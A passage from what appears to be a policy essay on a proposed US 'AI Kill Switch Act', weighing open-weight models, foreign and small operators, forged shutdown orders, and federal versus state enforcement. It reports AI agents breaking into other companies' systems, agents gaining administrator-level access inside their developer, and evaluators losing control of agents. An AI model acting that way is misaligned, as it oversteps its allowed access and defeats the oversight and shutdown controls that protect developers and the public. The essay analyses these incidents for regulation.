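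### Models that nobody can recall

*Open weights.* A developer can't switch off copies of a model whose weights it has published. Hosting sites can remove the download link, but people keep the copies they already have. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that sell access to a model through a hosted service, so a company that only publishes weights would probably be exempt. But the bill directs officials, when updating its definitions, to consider how developers release their weights.

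In *Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's ‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year (2026)*, Lieu argues that the "advanced closed-weight models" are the ones already hacking other companies. That is a good reason to start with them, but it will be a weaker one if open models become equally capable. For open models, the best time to enforce a safety duty is before release, because a release can't be undone. A general ban on open models would also have drawbacks, since Hugging Face relied on a model it could run itself to analyse the July attack.

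Suppose an overseas travel company runs an agent that breaks into an American airline's computers. If the agent uses a model hosted by an American developer, the developer can close the account, but if it uses a downloaded model, American officials need help from the other country. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow investigations abroad only "consistent with applicable law", so it would not give officials the right to search a foreign company's computers.

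The EU has more influence over foreign developers that want European customers. It requires them to appoint a representative in the EU and can keep their models off the market, which should be enough to make a large American laboratory answer questions. Bloomberg warns that formal proceedings could worsen relations with Washington, because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

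*Small operators.* A booking company with 20 employees would fall below every revenue threshold in these laws. SB 53's penalties apply only to large companies that train frontier models. An airline could sue the booking company for negligence, but the company might not be able to pay. The developer of a hosted model can partly fill this gap by requiring safeguards in its contract and suspending customers who ignore them, but nobody can do this to a small company running an open model.

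### Who else could use the off-switch?

A switch that can stop a model for every customer is also a target for attackers, who could use it to interrupt services at thousands of companies at once, perhaps including hospitals. A developer's own agents could also gain control of the switch, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to some of the company's internal systems in July.

Attackers could also forge an order. In 2021, hackers posing as police sent fake emergency requests to Apple and Meta and obtained customers' data. A company that received a shutdown order by email would need to confirm it with officials through a separate channel, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't specify how. Requiring two employees to approve a full shutdown would make abuse harder, but it would slow a real emergency stop. One solution is to let a single employee suspend one customer or one test,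 and require two to approve anything that affects everyone.

### Should federal law override the states?

State laws remain in force because Congress hasn't agreed on a federal framework (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws, because only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can override them. California Attorney General Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

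The case for a single federal law is strongest for technical requirements. A developer can meet both New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and California's 15-day deadline by following the shorter one, but it can't build one shutdown system to two incompatible designs. State officials may also lack the expertise to inspect a frontier laboratory, and several investigations of the same incident can waste time. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic would have preferred federal rules to separate state ones, but it supported SB 53 because it didn't expect AI development to pause until the federal government acted.

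The events of 2026 are a good argument against leaving enforcement to one federal agency. The Justice Department brought no public charges over the July attack, and the White House preferred a voluntary accord. According to Krishnan, Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could simply stop being "morally bound" by it. California investigated and sued, but it might have had to wait for a federal agency to act if federal law had made that agency the only enforcer.

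Congress could set uniform rules and still let states enforce them. Under the federal law on children's online privacy, for example, the rules are national but state attorneys general can sue companies that break them. The same arrangement for AI agents would give developers one set of technical requirements and let states act when the federal government didn't. However, states couldn't impose stricter requirements than Congress had.

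### Is it enough to control the largest developers?

One could accept all these gaps and still argue that a few large developers account for most of the danger. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported intrusions by their models. These companies are easy to find, have money to pay fines, and want access to American and European customers. As a hypothetical example, if they accounted for 80 percent of the expected harm and enforcement prevented half of that harm, the total would fall by 40 percent, a reduction few safety laws could be expected to achieve.

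The reply depends on the most dangerous capabilities staying with these companies. If open models catch up and the large developers' share of the harm falls to 40 percent, the same enforcement prevents only 20 percent of the total harm. The reply also depends on the law covering what the companies do before release, since the worst known intrusions began in tests.

The record may also exaggerate large developers' share of incidents. Anthropic found its three intrusions only by reviewing its past test runs, and a small operator is unlikely to carry out a similar review. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen has said that independent model-evaluation organisations also lost control of agents. Some of them are probably far too small to fall under a law with a $500 million threshold.
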